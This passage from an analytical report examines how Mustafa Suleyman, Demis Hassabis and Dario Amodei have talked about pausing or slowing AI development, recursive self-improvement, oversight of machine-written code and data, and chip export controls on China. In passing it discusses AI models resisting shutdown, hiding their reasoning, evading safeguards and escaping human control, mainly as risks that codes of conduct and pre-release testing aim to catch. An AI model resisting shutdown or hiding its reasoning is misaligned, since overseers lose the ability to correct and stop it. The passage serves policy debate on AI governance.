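The promise also did not depend on what rivals did, which makes it stronger than a conditional offer. To support it, Suleyman said in the interview hosted by Movistar Plus+ (2025) that Microsoft was 50 years old and very careful, and that 90% of the companies in the S&P 500 relied on it for email, operating systems and everyday software. Breaking the promise would damage Microsoft's reputation with these cautious customers, but only if outsiders found out.

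On 30 November 2026, Suleyman told Axios more bluntly, "If we can't align it we should not build it." He added that in that case "we should stop entirely", because the purpose of AI was to improve human wellbeing. The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) reported the remarks, and International Business Times' *Microsoft AI chief* (2026) presented them as advice to all AI companies. Amodei published his own promise to stop on the same day.

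It is unclear what "can't" means. If it means "can't yet", by Suleyman's own 2025 account nobody should be building a general, self-improving superintelligence now, because nobody knows how to align one. If it means "can't ever", the rule may never apply, since researchers who have failed to align a system can always say they need more time. Current models are also partly aligned, and he gave no standard for how much misbehavior is too much.

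There may be little time to settle this. A week later, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’* that Suleyman expected models to exceed human performance by 2028 at the latest. The five years he mentioned around the Bletchley summit also end in 2028.

### Coordination and a code of conduct

Between those two promises, in September 2026, several AI leaders called for a slower pace. Suleyman told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that "now's the time for coordination", which he said meant "disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties". Disclosure would make an agreement to slow down easier to check, but a company could disclose everything without slowing down. Suleyman would not say whether Microsoft was joining any safety pact.

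Suleyman was cautious about embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had just promised to let into Anthropic. He said laboratories had discussed the idea for years but still had to find a neutral third party, define the job, set a starting date and settle the details with regulators. He also dismissed an estimate by Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, that AI had more than a 10% chance of wiping out humanity, calling it "not really a helpful frame", according to Herrera.

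On the same day, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing". Suleyman called the code a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). The 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It forbids models to resist being shut down or to hide their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*).

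A model could obey both rules while designing its successor if it showed its reasoning and let people switch it off. The rules still help, because the oversight Suleyman asked for in 2023 requires a supervisor who can follow a model's reasoning and stop it.

### Three hard cases

A government that turned the ban into law would have to decide which ordinary uses of AI in model building violate it, which depends on what counts as the AI's "self". Salvaggio (2026) asks what that self is in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Companies today generally train a model, fix its internal settings and then train a new one. When Claude writes code that trains a later Claude, it could be described as improving itself or as helping to build a different system.

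The table applies the 2023 rule and two readings of the 2025 one to three cases.

| What the model does | 2023: no updating its own code without oversight | 2025: no self-improvement, if the successor is a different system | 2025: no self-improvement, if the successor counts as the same system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes training code that a person approves | Allowed, if the person really checks it | Allowed | Banned |
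| Tunes the kernels that run on the chips | Banned only if it runs on those kernels itself and nobody checks them | Banned only if it runs on them itself | Banned, if its successor uses them |
| Generates its successor's training data | Allowed, because no code changes | Allowed | Banned |

**Training code.** Whether the first case breaks the 2023 rule depends on how carefully the person reads each change to the code. An engineer who spends half an hour on each change can check 16 in an eight-hour day. If AI agents propose 200 changes a day, the same engineer has less than two and a half minutes for each, and will approve code that nobody has understood. To spend half an hour on every change, the company would need 13 engineers doing nothing else.

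A strict oversight requirement would therefore also limit speed, because research could go no faster than people could review it, while a lax one would limit very little. The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had recently improved at twice their earlier rate, and attributed 80% of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty, to AI help with coding. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful. If the estimate is about right, AI can greatly speed up model building while people still direct the work, which the 2023 rule would allow.

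A kernel is a small program that carries out a basic operation on a chip, such as multiplying large tables of numbers. If one kernel takes up 40% of the time in a training run and a model rewrites it to go twice as fast, the run takes 80% as long, so the company can do a quarter more training on the same chips.

This is the easiest of the three to supervise. Engineers can run the old and new kernels on the same inputs, compare the answers and time them. If the model runs on that kernel, it has literally updated its own code, but the change affects its speed and hardly changes its goals or abilities. Its successor benefits in the same way. A sensible ban would allow this, though the gains would still speed up AI development.

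When an older model writes training data for a newer one, it does not change any code, so the 2023 wording would not cover this case. But training data shapes what a model knows and how it behaves, so the newer model could pick up a fault from the older model's examples.

Checking those examples is hard. If the model writes 10 million of them, 100 contain a harmful flaw, and reviewers read 10,000 chosen at random, the reviewers have only about a one in ten chance of seeing a flawed one. They could do better if they knew what to look for or tested the trained successor instead, but simply having a person approve the data would give little protection.

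The 2023 wording is therefore strictest about the change that is easiest to check, and it doesn't cover the one that is hardest to check. The broad reading of the 2025 rule covers all three kinds of change, but it would also forbid much ordinary engineering and require every leading company to give up tools it already uses. A better test would be whether a person understood the change well enough to reject it and had the power to do so. Tuned kernels usually pass that test, training code passes when someone genuinely reviews it, and machine-written training data often fails.

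Even that test applies to only one change at a time. A company could use AI for all three jobs, have people approve every step, and still be far along toward full recursive self-improvement. To prevent that, a rule would have to limit how much of the whole process AI may do, or how fast the results may improve. Such a rule would limit pace rather than ban a capability.

### What Inflection and Microsoft did

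In June 2023 Inflection raised $1.3 billion from investors including Microsoft, Nvidia and Bill Gates, and said it was building a cluster of 22,000 H100 chips. That is about a fifth of the capacity that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2023, though Inflection was much smaller and had far fewer users. The buildup did not conflict with Suleyman's 2023 rule, which did not limit the size of models, and it fit his view at the time that there was no reason to slow down.

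When Suleyman moved to Microsoft, the company's agreement with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the compute it could use to train a model, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*. OpenAI had once suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit the growth of compute. The limit on Microsoft was binding, but it was part of a commercial contract and kept a partner of OpenAI from becoming a competitor. The companies renegotiated in 2025, which left Microsoft free to build its own frontier models.

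Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) judged that the renegotiated deal and the new team showed Microsoft meant to catch up in the race to AGI. Suleyman wrote that he rejected "narratives about a race to AGI", but in the same essay he advertised a newly operational cluster of Nvidia's GB200 chips and invited ambitious researchers to work on the next generation of models. He also acknowledged a collective action problem, because developers of less safe superintelligence might be able to move faster. A company that is behind has an extra reason to want restrictions on the leaders, although that does not make the restrictions a bad idea.

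Microsoft announced seven more in-house models at its 2026 Build conference, including its first reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, and a coding model, MAI-Code-1. Suleyman said the aim was to keep developers "at the absolute frontier", TechRadar (2026) reported. A general reasoning model is broader than the specialized medical system in his essay, and engineers at any company can use a coding model to write code for training AI models.

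Microsoft also remained one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, with about 27% after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. By then OpenAI was working towards an automated AI researcher. Suleyman's restrictions cover only what his own team builds, so Microsoft still stands to profit if OpenAI automates AI research.

Microsoft's formal policy lets the company build a model that can do AI research if the safeguards are good enough. Suleyman's 2025 description of humanist superintelligence would rule out such a model, at least on the broad reading. The first version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from February 2025, included the ability to do AI research autonomously in its list of high-risk capabilities to track, and said Microsoft would pause development if it found a risk that it could not sufficiently reduce. Under the 2026 version, staff assess each tracked capability by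 working out who might misuse it, in what scenarios, and what technical obstacles they would face.

It is hard to tell from outside which of the two Microsoft follows in practice. The company appears never to have published what share of the code behind its models is written by AI, as Anthropic did with its 80% figure, or said whether its models generate training data for their successors. Suleyman wants laboratories to tell third parties how capable their models are, but to check whether Microsoft follows his own rule, those third parties would also need to know how it builds its models.

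## Demis Hassabis, 2022 to mid-2026: slowing down as AGI comes close

Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind with Suleyman and Shane Legg in 2010. In March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, he imagined that DeepMind might stop making its systems more powerful as they came close to AGI, so that the world's best scientists could study them. By January 2026, his forecast for AGI had moved several years closer. He said that month that he would support a pause if every company and every country joined it, a condition he had not set in 2022 and thought very hard to meet.

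### The "gray zone"

In an episode of DeepMind's own podcast from 15 March 2022, excerpted in *DeepMind: The Podcast* (2022), the presenter, Hannah Fry, asked Hassabis whether DeepMind had a responsibility to "hit pause at any point". "Potentially," Hassabis said. He thought that as systems approached a "gray zone" short of AGI, the best thing might be "to pause the pushing of the performance of these systems".

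Researchers would use the time to analyze the systems in minute detail, and perhaps to prove mathematically what the systems could and could not do. Hassabis wanted the best mathematicians for this work, and had already told one of them, Terence Tao, that it was more pressing than the Riemann hypothesis. He compared the team he had in mind to the Avengers, the comic-book superheroes.

The pause Hassabis described had no fixed length, unlike the six-month pause that Altman rejected in 2023. It would presumably end when the scientists understood the systems well enough to know their limits. But that might take a very long time, and Hassabis said only that the scientists could "maybe" prove things about the systems.

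It is less clear when the pause would begin. Hassabis expected AGI "in the next decade or two", and said he would watch for a truly original idea, a new scientific theory that held up, or a system that came up with its own problem to solve. These signs are hard to use as triggers, because people can always say that the latest idea was not original enough. In a 2026 talk at Stanford, transcribed by McDowell (2026), Hassabis said that DeepMind's AlphaGo had found new Go strategies in 2016, but that there were higher levels of creativity.

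Hassabis also did not say who would decide. One reader of the podcast excerpts asked whether he meant a worldwide pause or one at DeepMind alone, and why the mathematicians should wait for the gray zone before starting work. Another doubted that DeepMind could stop if it wanted to. This reader had the impression that DeepMind's safety committee had never used its powers, and predicted that Google, which had owned DeepMind since 2014, would ignore the committee once serious money was at stake. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, in April 2023. Hassabis runs the combined laboratory, but he would need Google's consent to stop the company's most important project.

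### The warning before ChatGPT and the race after it

Hassabis gave Time an interview in November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, according to the interviewer's later article, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), although Time didn't publish the interview until 12 January 2023, six weeks after the launch, in *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* (2023). Hassabis said, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things", and compared some people in the field to experimenters who don't realize that they are holding dangerous material. He urged care but did not say when anyone should stop.

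Less than four weeks after the article came out, the Swiss newspaper NZZ published an interview with Hassabis, *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis* (Fulterer, 2023). In her introduction, Fulterer reported that DeepMind was now working to compete with ChatGPT. Hassabis's response to ChatGPT's launch was "This is war," according to Fortune (2026).

At Stanford in May 2026, Hassabis said this was far from what he had planned. Ideally, he said, researchers would have built AGI in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory run jointly by many countries, with the best minds criticizing each other's work. AGI might then have arrived ten years later. He had not expected a model to learn language so well from the internet alone. Once one could, anyone with enough money and engineers could build a valuable product, and the race began.

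He also answered the common objection that slowing down would delay cures for diseases. In his plan, researchers would have produced specialized systems along the way, like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and which he said three million researchers use. That is a good answer where a specialized system is enough. Protein folding was unusually well suited to such a system because it had a clear goal and biologists had already worked out about 150,000 structures for the system to learn from. Some diseases may have neither a clear goal nor that kind of data.

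### The hunger strike

In September 2025, protesters asked Hassabis for a conditional promise. On 5 September Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London, and Denys Sheremet joined him on the third day. Guido Reichstadter was already on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco.

Waite (2025) reports in *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’* that Trazzi made a single demand in an open letter. He wanted Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would halt the development of frontier models "if all the other major AI companies in the West and China" did the same. DeepMind would not have to stop anything immediately. Trazzi said he had looked for something that would make the world better and that Hassabis might agree to within a couple of weeks. Sheremet pointed out that Hassabis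 had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and wanted his actions to match it.

Trazzi wrote that a close colleague of Hassabis had passed the letter on. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that Trazzi then fainted and ended his fast on the advice of two doctors, while Sheremet planned to continue. Pulse's *AI Safety Activists Launch Hunger Strike at Google DeepMind* relayed a reply from Google DeepMind that discussed safety, governance and the benefits of AI but did not answer the demand.

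The promise would not have required Google to change anything until every large rival stopped. But by making it, Google would have conceded that stopping could be right, and doing so in response to a hunger strike might have encouraged more hunger strikes.

### Davos, January 2026

Four months later, Hassabis came close to saying what Trazzi had asked for. He appeared with Amodei at the World Economic Forum in Davos on a panel called "The Day After AGI", chaired by Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist. According to the Forum's transcript, Hassabis said it might be good to have "a slightly slower pace than we're currently predicting", slower even than his own forecast, "so that we can get this right societally". He added that this would require some coordination.

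In 2022 Hassabis wanted to give scientists time to understand the systems. By the time of the panel, he mainly wanted to give society time, and he complained that too few economists were thinking about what would happen after AGI. He still cared about the technical problem, which he called "very tractable" if people had the time and space to work on it, but much harder if separate projects were racing each other.

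Amodei said he would prefer Hassabis's longer timeline. "Well, you could just slow down," said Beddoes. Amodei replied that rivals abroad were building the same technology, and argued for denying China advanced chips. At the end, Beddoes suggested that everybody should hope AGI took a little longer. The transcript attributes the reply, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world," to Hassabis, but Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* attributes it to Amodei. Speech-recognition software produced the transcript and may have confused the speakers. Beddoes told them both that they could do something about the timeline.

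Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis more directly in an interview in Davos on 20 January. She asked whether he would advocate a pause in a perfect world where he knew that every other company and country would pause too. "I think so," he said. He described his old hope that researchers would take the last steps to AGI together, in an international body like CERN. But he said it was no use for one company, one nation or even the whole West to do this unless the world agreed on at least some minimum standards. If governments could not agree, he hoped the leading laboratories would cooperate on safety.

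This was still less than Trazzi wanted, because he had asked what DeepMind would do and Hassabis said only what he would advocate. The campaign group Stop The AI Race (2026) nevertheless announced that "Demis has taken the first step" and that public pressure works. It reported that he was open to its request but saw international coordination as a bottleneck. The protests may have helped get the question asked, but they probably did not change his mind, because he had been describing a pause near AGI since at least 2022.

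In an interview before the forum, he also said that shortages of memory chips and companies' growing reluctance to publish their research were holding AI back. "Look, it may be a good thing that it's not as fast," he told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*. A shortage affects every company to some degree without a treaty, but nobody controls when the slowdown starts or stops, and Google was planning a huge expansion of its data centers at the time.

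### A condition that may never be met

Hassabis had already explained why his condition would be hard to meet. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, where the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, he told Axios (2025) that rules for AI had to be international but that this seemed "very difficult for the world to do". He pointed to climate change, on which countries were cooperating less than before. He had no specific plan for improving cooperation.

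In Transformer, Shakeel Hashim criticized the Davos statements. He wrote that Hassabis and Amodei wanted governments to rescue them from a prisoner's dilemma the same week that Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney told the forum that the international order was breaking apart. The more governments have to agree, the less likely it is that Hassabis will have to act on his answer.

In the stag hunt, slowing down becomes much harder to justify as the number of rivals grows. With one rival, a company had to be 87.5% sure that the rival would slow down before doing so itself. If it has ten rivals that decide independently, and slowing is worthwhile only if all ten slow, each must be about 98.7% likely to slow down to give the same 87.5% confidence. If each is 90% likely to slow down, the chance that all ten do is only 35%.

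Those numbers overstate the problem in two ways. Rivals don't decide independently, because each is more likely to slow down if it sees the others doing so. Also, very few countries can build frontier models. On the panel, Hassabis named the United States and China as the main competitors, and the question in Trazzi's letter covered only companies in the West and China. An agreement between two governments is hard to reach, but far easier than one among all governments.

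Hassabis's view of China also suggests that a short Western slowdown could be of some use without Chinese consent. Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026) reports that he told Bloomberg the best Chinese companies were "maybe only six months behind" and had not yet shown that they could innovate beyond the frontier. He also said that one of them, DeepSeek, had relied partly on Western models. If he was right, Western companies could have paused for three months and kept a lead of about three months. They might have kept more, because a company that learns by following others slows down when the leaders do. A pause of several years would not have worked, and even a short one would have required all the leading Western companies to take part.

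### Does it help to say so?

Google would want OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down whether or not it planned to slow down itself, which is a reason to doubt a promise from Google to do so. Aumann raised this objection to promises in the stag hunt.

The objection is weaker when the listener is a government. A company that secretly prefers to race has no reason to voice support for a universal pause to a government that could impose one, because the government might believe the company and do so. Ministers considering such a pause also need to know whether the companies would fight it. So a government can learn more from Hassabis's answer than OpenAI can, provided the government could impose a pause on both Google and its rivals.

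Campaigners can also base demands on public statements. In February 2026 more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta to demand that chief executives publicly support a pause, which PauseAI (2026) described as a first step towards binding international regulation. Stop The AI Race called a march in San Francisco for 21 March to make the same request of Altman, Musk and Amodei that it had made of Hassabis. Its proposal added independent auditors to check that everybody had stopped. The novelist Robin Sloan, who joined a Stop The AI Race march in San Francisco, wrote that he would not have joined a general protest against AI. He admired the demand because it was specific and the companies could conceivably meet it.

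Even so, "I think so" is a weak commitment. Google could have made a stronger one by naming the companies that had to join, saying what it would stop doing, and accepting outside inspection. It could have done so without stopping anything until the other companies did.

By May 2026, Hassabis was calling for governments to step in. He told the Stanford audience that the companies were in a prisoner's dilemma, because making a model safer takes longer and "a defector has some advantage". He said this had to change urgently, partly through government involvement, but that ordinary regulation was too slow for AI. He promised a plan later in the year.

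### The standards body of July 2026

In his July essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. The AI industry would provide most of the body's funding, and its board would include independent experts.

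The body would first choose a set of benchmarks. Any model that passed certain thresholds on them would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer would be a "Frontier Lab". At first, these labs would voluntarily share each new model up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model, including Chinese and open ones, would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

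Hassabis wrote near the end of the plan that the body's role could expand if the situation became serious enough, "including coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". He did not say who would judge it necessary, what they would have to find, how long the slowdown would last or whether a company could refuse. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* described a watchdog with the power to coordinate a slowdown, which is different from the power to order one.

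The plan's one firm power is to keep a model off the American market. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once a model turned out to be dangerous. That is a little unfair, since under the compulsory version the model would fail its tests and the company could not sell it to Americans. The company would then also have less money to train its next model.

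But the tests come just before release, so they would do little about recursive self-improvement. Eli Tyre, a critic of the plan, asked whether a company would be exempt if it kept a model for internal use. The essay does not say the body could inspect unreleased models or training plans, and the body would need to inspect both to know whether a slowdown was happening.

The review itself would not slow progress much either. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and Gemini 3 in November, just under eight months later. A 30-day wait is about an eighth of that interval, and the company's researchers could work on the next model in the meantime.

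The plan went further than Hassabis's remarks in Davos in January, when he said that action by one country was no use without wider agreement. He now wanted the United States to go first, hoping that its rules would become the basis for international ones. He had spent months discussing the plan with the Trump administration, European officials and other laboratory leaders, and told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year. He said the laboratory leaders agreed at a high level that the industry needed to go in this direction.

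### What Google DeepMind did meanwhile

Hassabis's forecasts and his remarks about slowing down fit together awkwardly.

| | When he expected AGI | What he said about slowing down | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | In the next decade or two | Pausing the push for performance might be best | None, except that AGI was close |
| January 2026 | 50% likely by 2030 | A slightly slower pace would be good, and he would advocate a full pause | Coordination for the slower pace; every company and country for the pause |
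| May 2026 | 2030, give or take a year | Ideally AGI would have come perhaps ten years later | A magic wand |
| July 2026 | Probably in "a few short years" | A standards body could coordinate a slowdown | "If deemed necessary" |

His company sped up over the same period. Google released its first Gemini model in December 2023, Gemini 2.0 in December 2024, and both Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 in 2025. On the Davos panel where he said a slower pace would be good, Hassabis also said that he had restored a "startup mentality" to the organization and that it was getting used to shipping models in Google's products "more and more quickly". Beddoes noted that OpenAI had declared a "code red" in response. The following month, Fortune (2026) reported that Gemini was quickly taking users from OpenAI.

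None of this breaks a promise, because his condition was not met. For the same reason, Google's speed is not evidence of whether Hassabis meant what he said. A better test is what the company did about safety when it could have acted alone with little disadvantage. Its record on that is mixed. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing details of its safety testing or giving Britain's AI Security Institute access to the model beforehand. Sixteen months later, Hassabis was asking every leading laboratory to share its models before release.

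Another of Hassabis's public commitments has held up poorly. In 2018, he and DeepMind signed a pledge not to take part in developing lethal autonomous weapons. It was unconditional and much more explicit than anything he has said about a pause. In February 2025, he co-wrote the post announcing that Google had dropped the ban on weapons from its AI principles, and in 2026 Google agreed to let the American military use its models for any lawful purpose. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had tried to stop the deal, resigned over it. Hassabis maintains that the principles have not changed.

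His definition of AGI could also make a pause come too late. It includes the creativity to come up with a new scientific hypothesis, and at Davos he said it also included robotics. But an AI that builds better AI may not need to handle objects or propose a theory of physics. On the same panel, he spoke of the "self-improvement loop that we're all working on". He was unsure whether the loop could close completely without people, but said he could "definitely see that working" in coding and mathematics. If Google waited until his kind of AGI was close, its models might already be doing most of the work of designing their successors.

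## Dario Amodei, 2023 to early 2026: slowing down versus racing China

At Davos, Amodei refused to slow down while China was racing. He based this on an argument he had been developing since 2023, that the United States would gain time by refusing to sell China advanced chips and could use some of that time to be careful. He relied on this argument until September 2026, when he began calling for a slower pace.

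### How the argument developed

*Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) reports that in a 2023 interview, Amodei put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 10% to 25%. That July he told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should secure its whole AI supply chain, from chip-making equipment to the models on companies' servers, to keep its lead and to keep the technology away from bad actors. He also called for a system to test and audit powerful new models. He did not recommend a pause, which an open letter had called for four months earlier.

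Amodei set out a fuller plan in October 2024, in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He writes about "powerful AI" rather than AGI. He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a remote worker can do on a computer, can work alone for weeks, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Such a model does not need a body, so it could arrive well before AGI as Hassabis defines it, which includes robotics.

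Amodei saw no strong reason to expect such AI to favor democracy, so he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and deny its adversaries chips and chip-making equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until its adversaries preferred accepting the same deal to competing. Corr welcomed the plan and thought it might bring democracy to China, but only if the democracies had a monopoly on the most powerful AI.

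Three months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that matched some of the best American ones at lower cost, and many people concluded that export controls on chips had failed. Amodei disagreed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He argued that better methods make a given model cheaper to train, but that a company with more chips still gets a better model from the same methods. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips, and thought it would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that China would also have such AI if it could get millions of chips. Otherwise, the United States and its allies would have it alone for a time, and might make their lead permanent, because AI can help build smarter AI.

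Amodei thus treated recursive self-improvement as a reason to get there first. He did not suggest in that essay that anyone should use the lead to go more carefully. Anthropic similarly prioritized the lead when it commented on the Paris summit of February 2025. It listed three subjects for the next summit, and put the need for democracies to keep the lead ahead of the risks of AI and the economic disruption.

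In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, Amodei said he supported talks with China about AI but didn't expect much from them. He said he could imagine democracies passing laws to restrain their own companies, but found it hard to imagine two rival powers slowing down much when the prize was so valuable.

In April, Amodei published *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Interpretability is research into how models work internally, and he feared that models would become extremely powerful before it was ready. He suggested that if export controls gave democracies a lead of one or two years, they could spend part of it on making interpretability work. "We can't stop the bus," he wrote, "but we can steer it." In May he made much the same point to Axios, comparing AI to a train.

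He put all of this together in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of some 20,000 words that came out on 26 January 2026, the week after Davos. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. The argument about pace has four premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming, whoever builds it.
2. It would be worse for an authoritarian state to lead in AI than for democracies to run the risks of moving fast.
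3. Chip controls widen the democracies' lead.
4. Democracies can spend part of a wider lead on building AI more carefully.

Amodei concluded that stopping AI or even substantially slowing it was "fundamentally untenable", but that chip controls could allow "a slight moderation". In his view, laws and industry standards would deal with the race among companies in the democracies.

### Would powerful AI come anyway?

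Amodei thinks the method for building powerful AI is so simple that somebody was probably bound to find it once the transistor existed. He wrote that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would continue.

He is probably right about a single company. But even if somebody will eventually build powerful AI, it doesn't follow that nobody can delay it. The method may be simple, but the resources it requires are scarce. Amodei expected it to take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and he told the Council on Foreign Relations that until DeepSeek, only three to five companies, all American, could build frontier models. When the moderator asked what might stop progress, he put an interruption in the chip supply first, for example from a military conflict over the small territory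 where nearly all the chips are made. Because the technology depends on so few factories, governments could slow it down if they agreed to.

Amodei doubts that they would agree, partly because he sees no way to enforce a deal. His own case for export controls gives some reason to think a deal could be enforced. He argued in 2025 that smugglers can hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but would struggle to hide $10 billion or $100 billion, and that a million chips might be difficult to move in secret. Stocks that large would also be easier for treaty inspectors to find. Inspectors would have a harder job than customs officers because they would also have to find out what people were doing with the chips, but the main obstacle would be political.

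### Would a Chinese lead be worse than haste?

Dictators need soldiers, police and censors, who sometimes refuse to carry out orders. Amodei fears that AI would remove this limit through autonomous weapons, surveillance of everybody's communications, and propaganda written for each individual. He considers the Chinese Communist Party the most likely to build this kind of dictatorship, because it is strong in AI, rules autocratically and already has a surveillance system. He thinks other countries might be unable to resist, and compares a war against powerful AI to one between humans and mice.

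Amodei acknowledges that taking time over safety conflicts with staying ahead, but he doesn't say how much of one he would give up for the other. The choice depends on how likely and how bad each risk is. In an invented example, racing raises the chance of losing control of AI from 10% to 25% but, if people keep control, lowers the chance that an authoritarian state becomes dominant from 40% to 10%. Going slowly then ends in one of these disasters 46% of the time, and racing 32.5% of the time. Racing is better if the disasters are equally bad, but going slowly is better if losing control is more than 1.9 times as bad. It could be that much worse because it could kill everyone, while a dictatorship might one day fall.

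Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks the chance of losing control is far higher than in this example. Tegmark (2024) argues in *The Hopium Wars* that people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so both sides lose if either builds it. He calls this a "suicide race".

Amodei accepts that AI could escape human control, but denies that anyone can show from theory that this is inevitable, or even probable. He says the theory is based on the assumption that models relentlessly pursue a single goal, whereas real models have turned out to be psychologically complex. Much of the disagreement about racing China is therefore about how hard AI is to control.

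Amodei acknowledges that a lead for the democracies would also bring dangers, which would reduce what the world gains from it. Very few people are needed to run an army of drones, so a handful of officials could turn one on their own country. He ranks democracies second among those who might use AI to seize power, after the Chinese Communist Party, and AI companies fourth.

### How far behind is China?

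The answer depends a good deal on whether one compares models, chips or data centers. The table draws on Amodei's statements, two estimates by Epoch AI, Hassabis's estimate at Davos (from Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool*, 2026), and Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses benchmark scores.

| Date | Who | Comparison | China's position |
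|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Amodei | DeepSeek-V3 with American models | 7 to 10 months behind |
| March 2025 | Amodei | Huawei's chips with Nvidia's | About four years behind |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | Chinese AI with American AI | Months behind |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Downloadable models with closed ones, in cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months behind |
| November 2026 | Epoch AI | A large Huawei data center with the world's largest | About 7% of the capacity |
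| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro with the best public closed models | About three months behind |

The October estimate is for downloadable models in general, but the best of those are Chinese. These model comparisons may all understate the American lead, because American companies have stronger models they have not released. Even so, China was far closer in models than in hardware or money. Brookings cites an estimate that private AI investment in the United States in 2025 was more than 23 times China's reported figure, although the Chinese figure omits much of the state's funding.

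A big advantage in chips gives a surprisingly small lead in time. Suppose the United States has ten times China's computing power, and both countries' computing power grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates frontier training compute has. Suppose also that better algorithms make each chip four times as useful every year, as Amodei guessed in January 2025. Effective computing power then grows 20-fold a year, and China reaches today's American level in about nine months.

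Controls could lengthen that delay to about 20 months if they stopped China's stock of chips from growing, so that only its algorithms improved. But if AI began to speed up AI research and effective computing power grew 100-fold a year in both countries, the same advantage in chips would delay China by only six months.

China can also catch up by stealing AI companies' secrets, which chip controls don't prevent. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that many of the industry's secrets are worth $100 million and fit in a few lines of code, and that Chinese spies may be succeeding in stealing them.

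### Do the controls make China self-reliant?

The export controls had gaps from the start. In January 2025, Amodei discussed a report that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips. The reported chips included H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, and H20s, which it still could. They also included H100s, which the United States had never allowed Nvidia to sell to China, so any H100s DeepSeek had must have been smuggled. Amodei took this mix as evidence that the controls were working, since DeepSeek would otherwise have had only H100s. He also thought it would be much harder to smuggle millions of chips.

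A year later, the American government was instead preparing to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a more powerful chip than the H20. In an interview reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026), Amodei called this "crazy" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes money from selling chips to China, has been the best-known critic of the controls. In May 2025 he called them a failure, saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95% to 50% in four years and that the controls had given Chinese chipmakers the motivation and government support to develop faster. He would rather have the world's developers, including China's, depend on American technology.

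Amodei conceded to the Council on Foreign Relations that export controls might stimulate China's chip industry, and said he expected it to catch up over ten or twenty years. But he thinks China is determined to make its own chips whatever the United States does, so selling it American ones would only help it in the meantime. There is some evidence for this view. When the United States let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it, which suggests they wanted more than just the best available chips.

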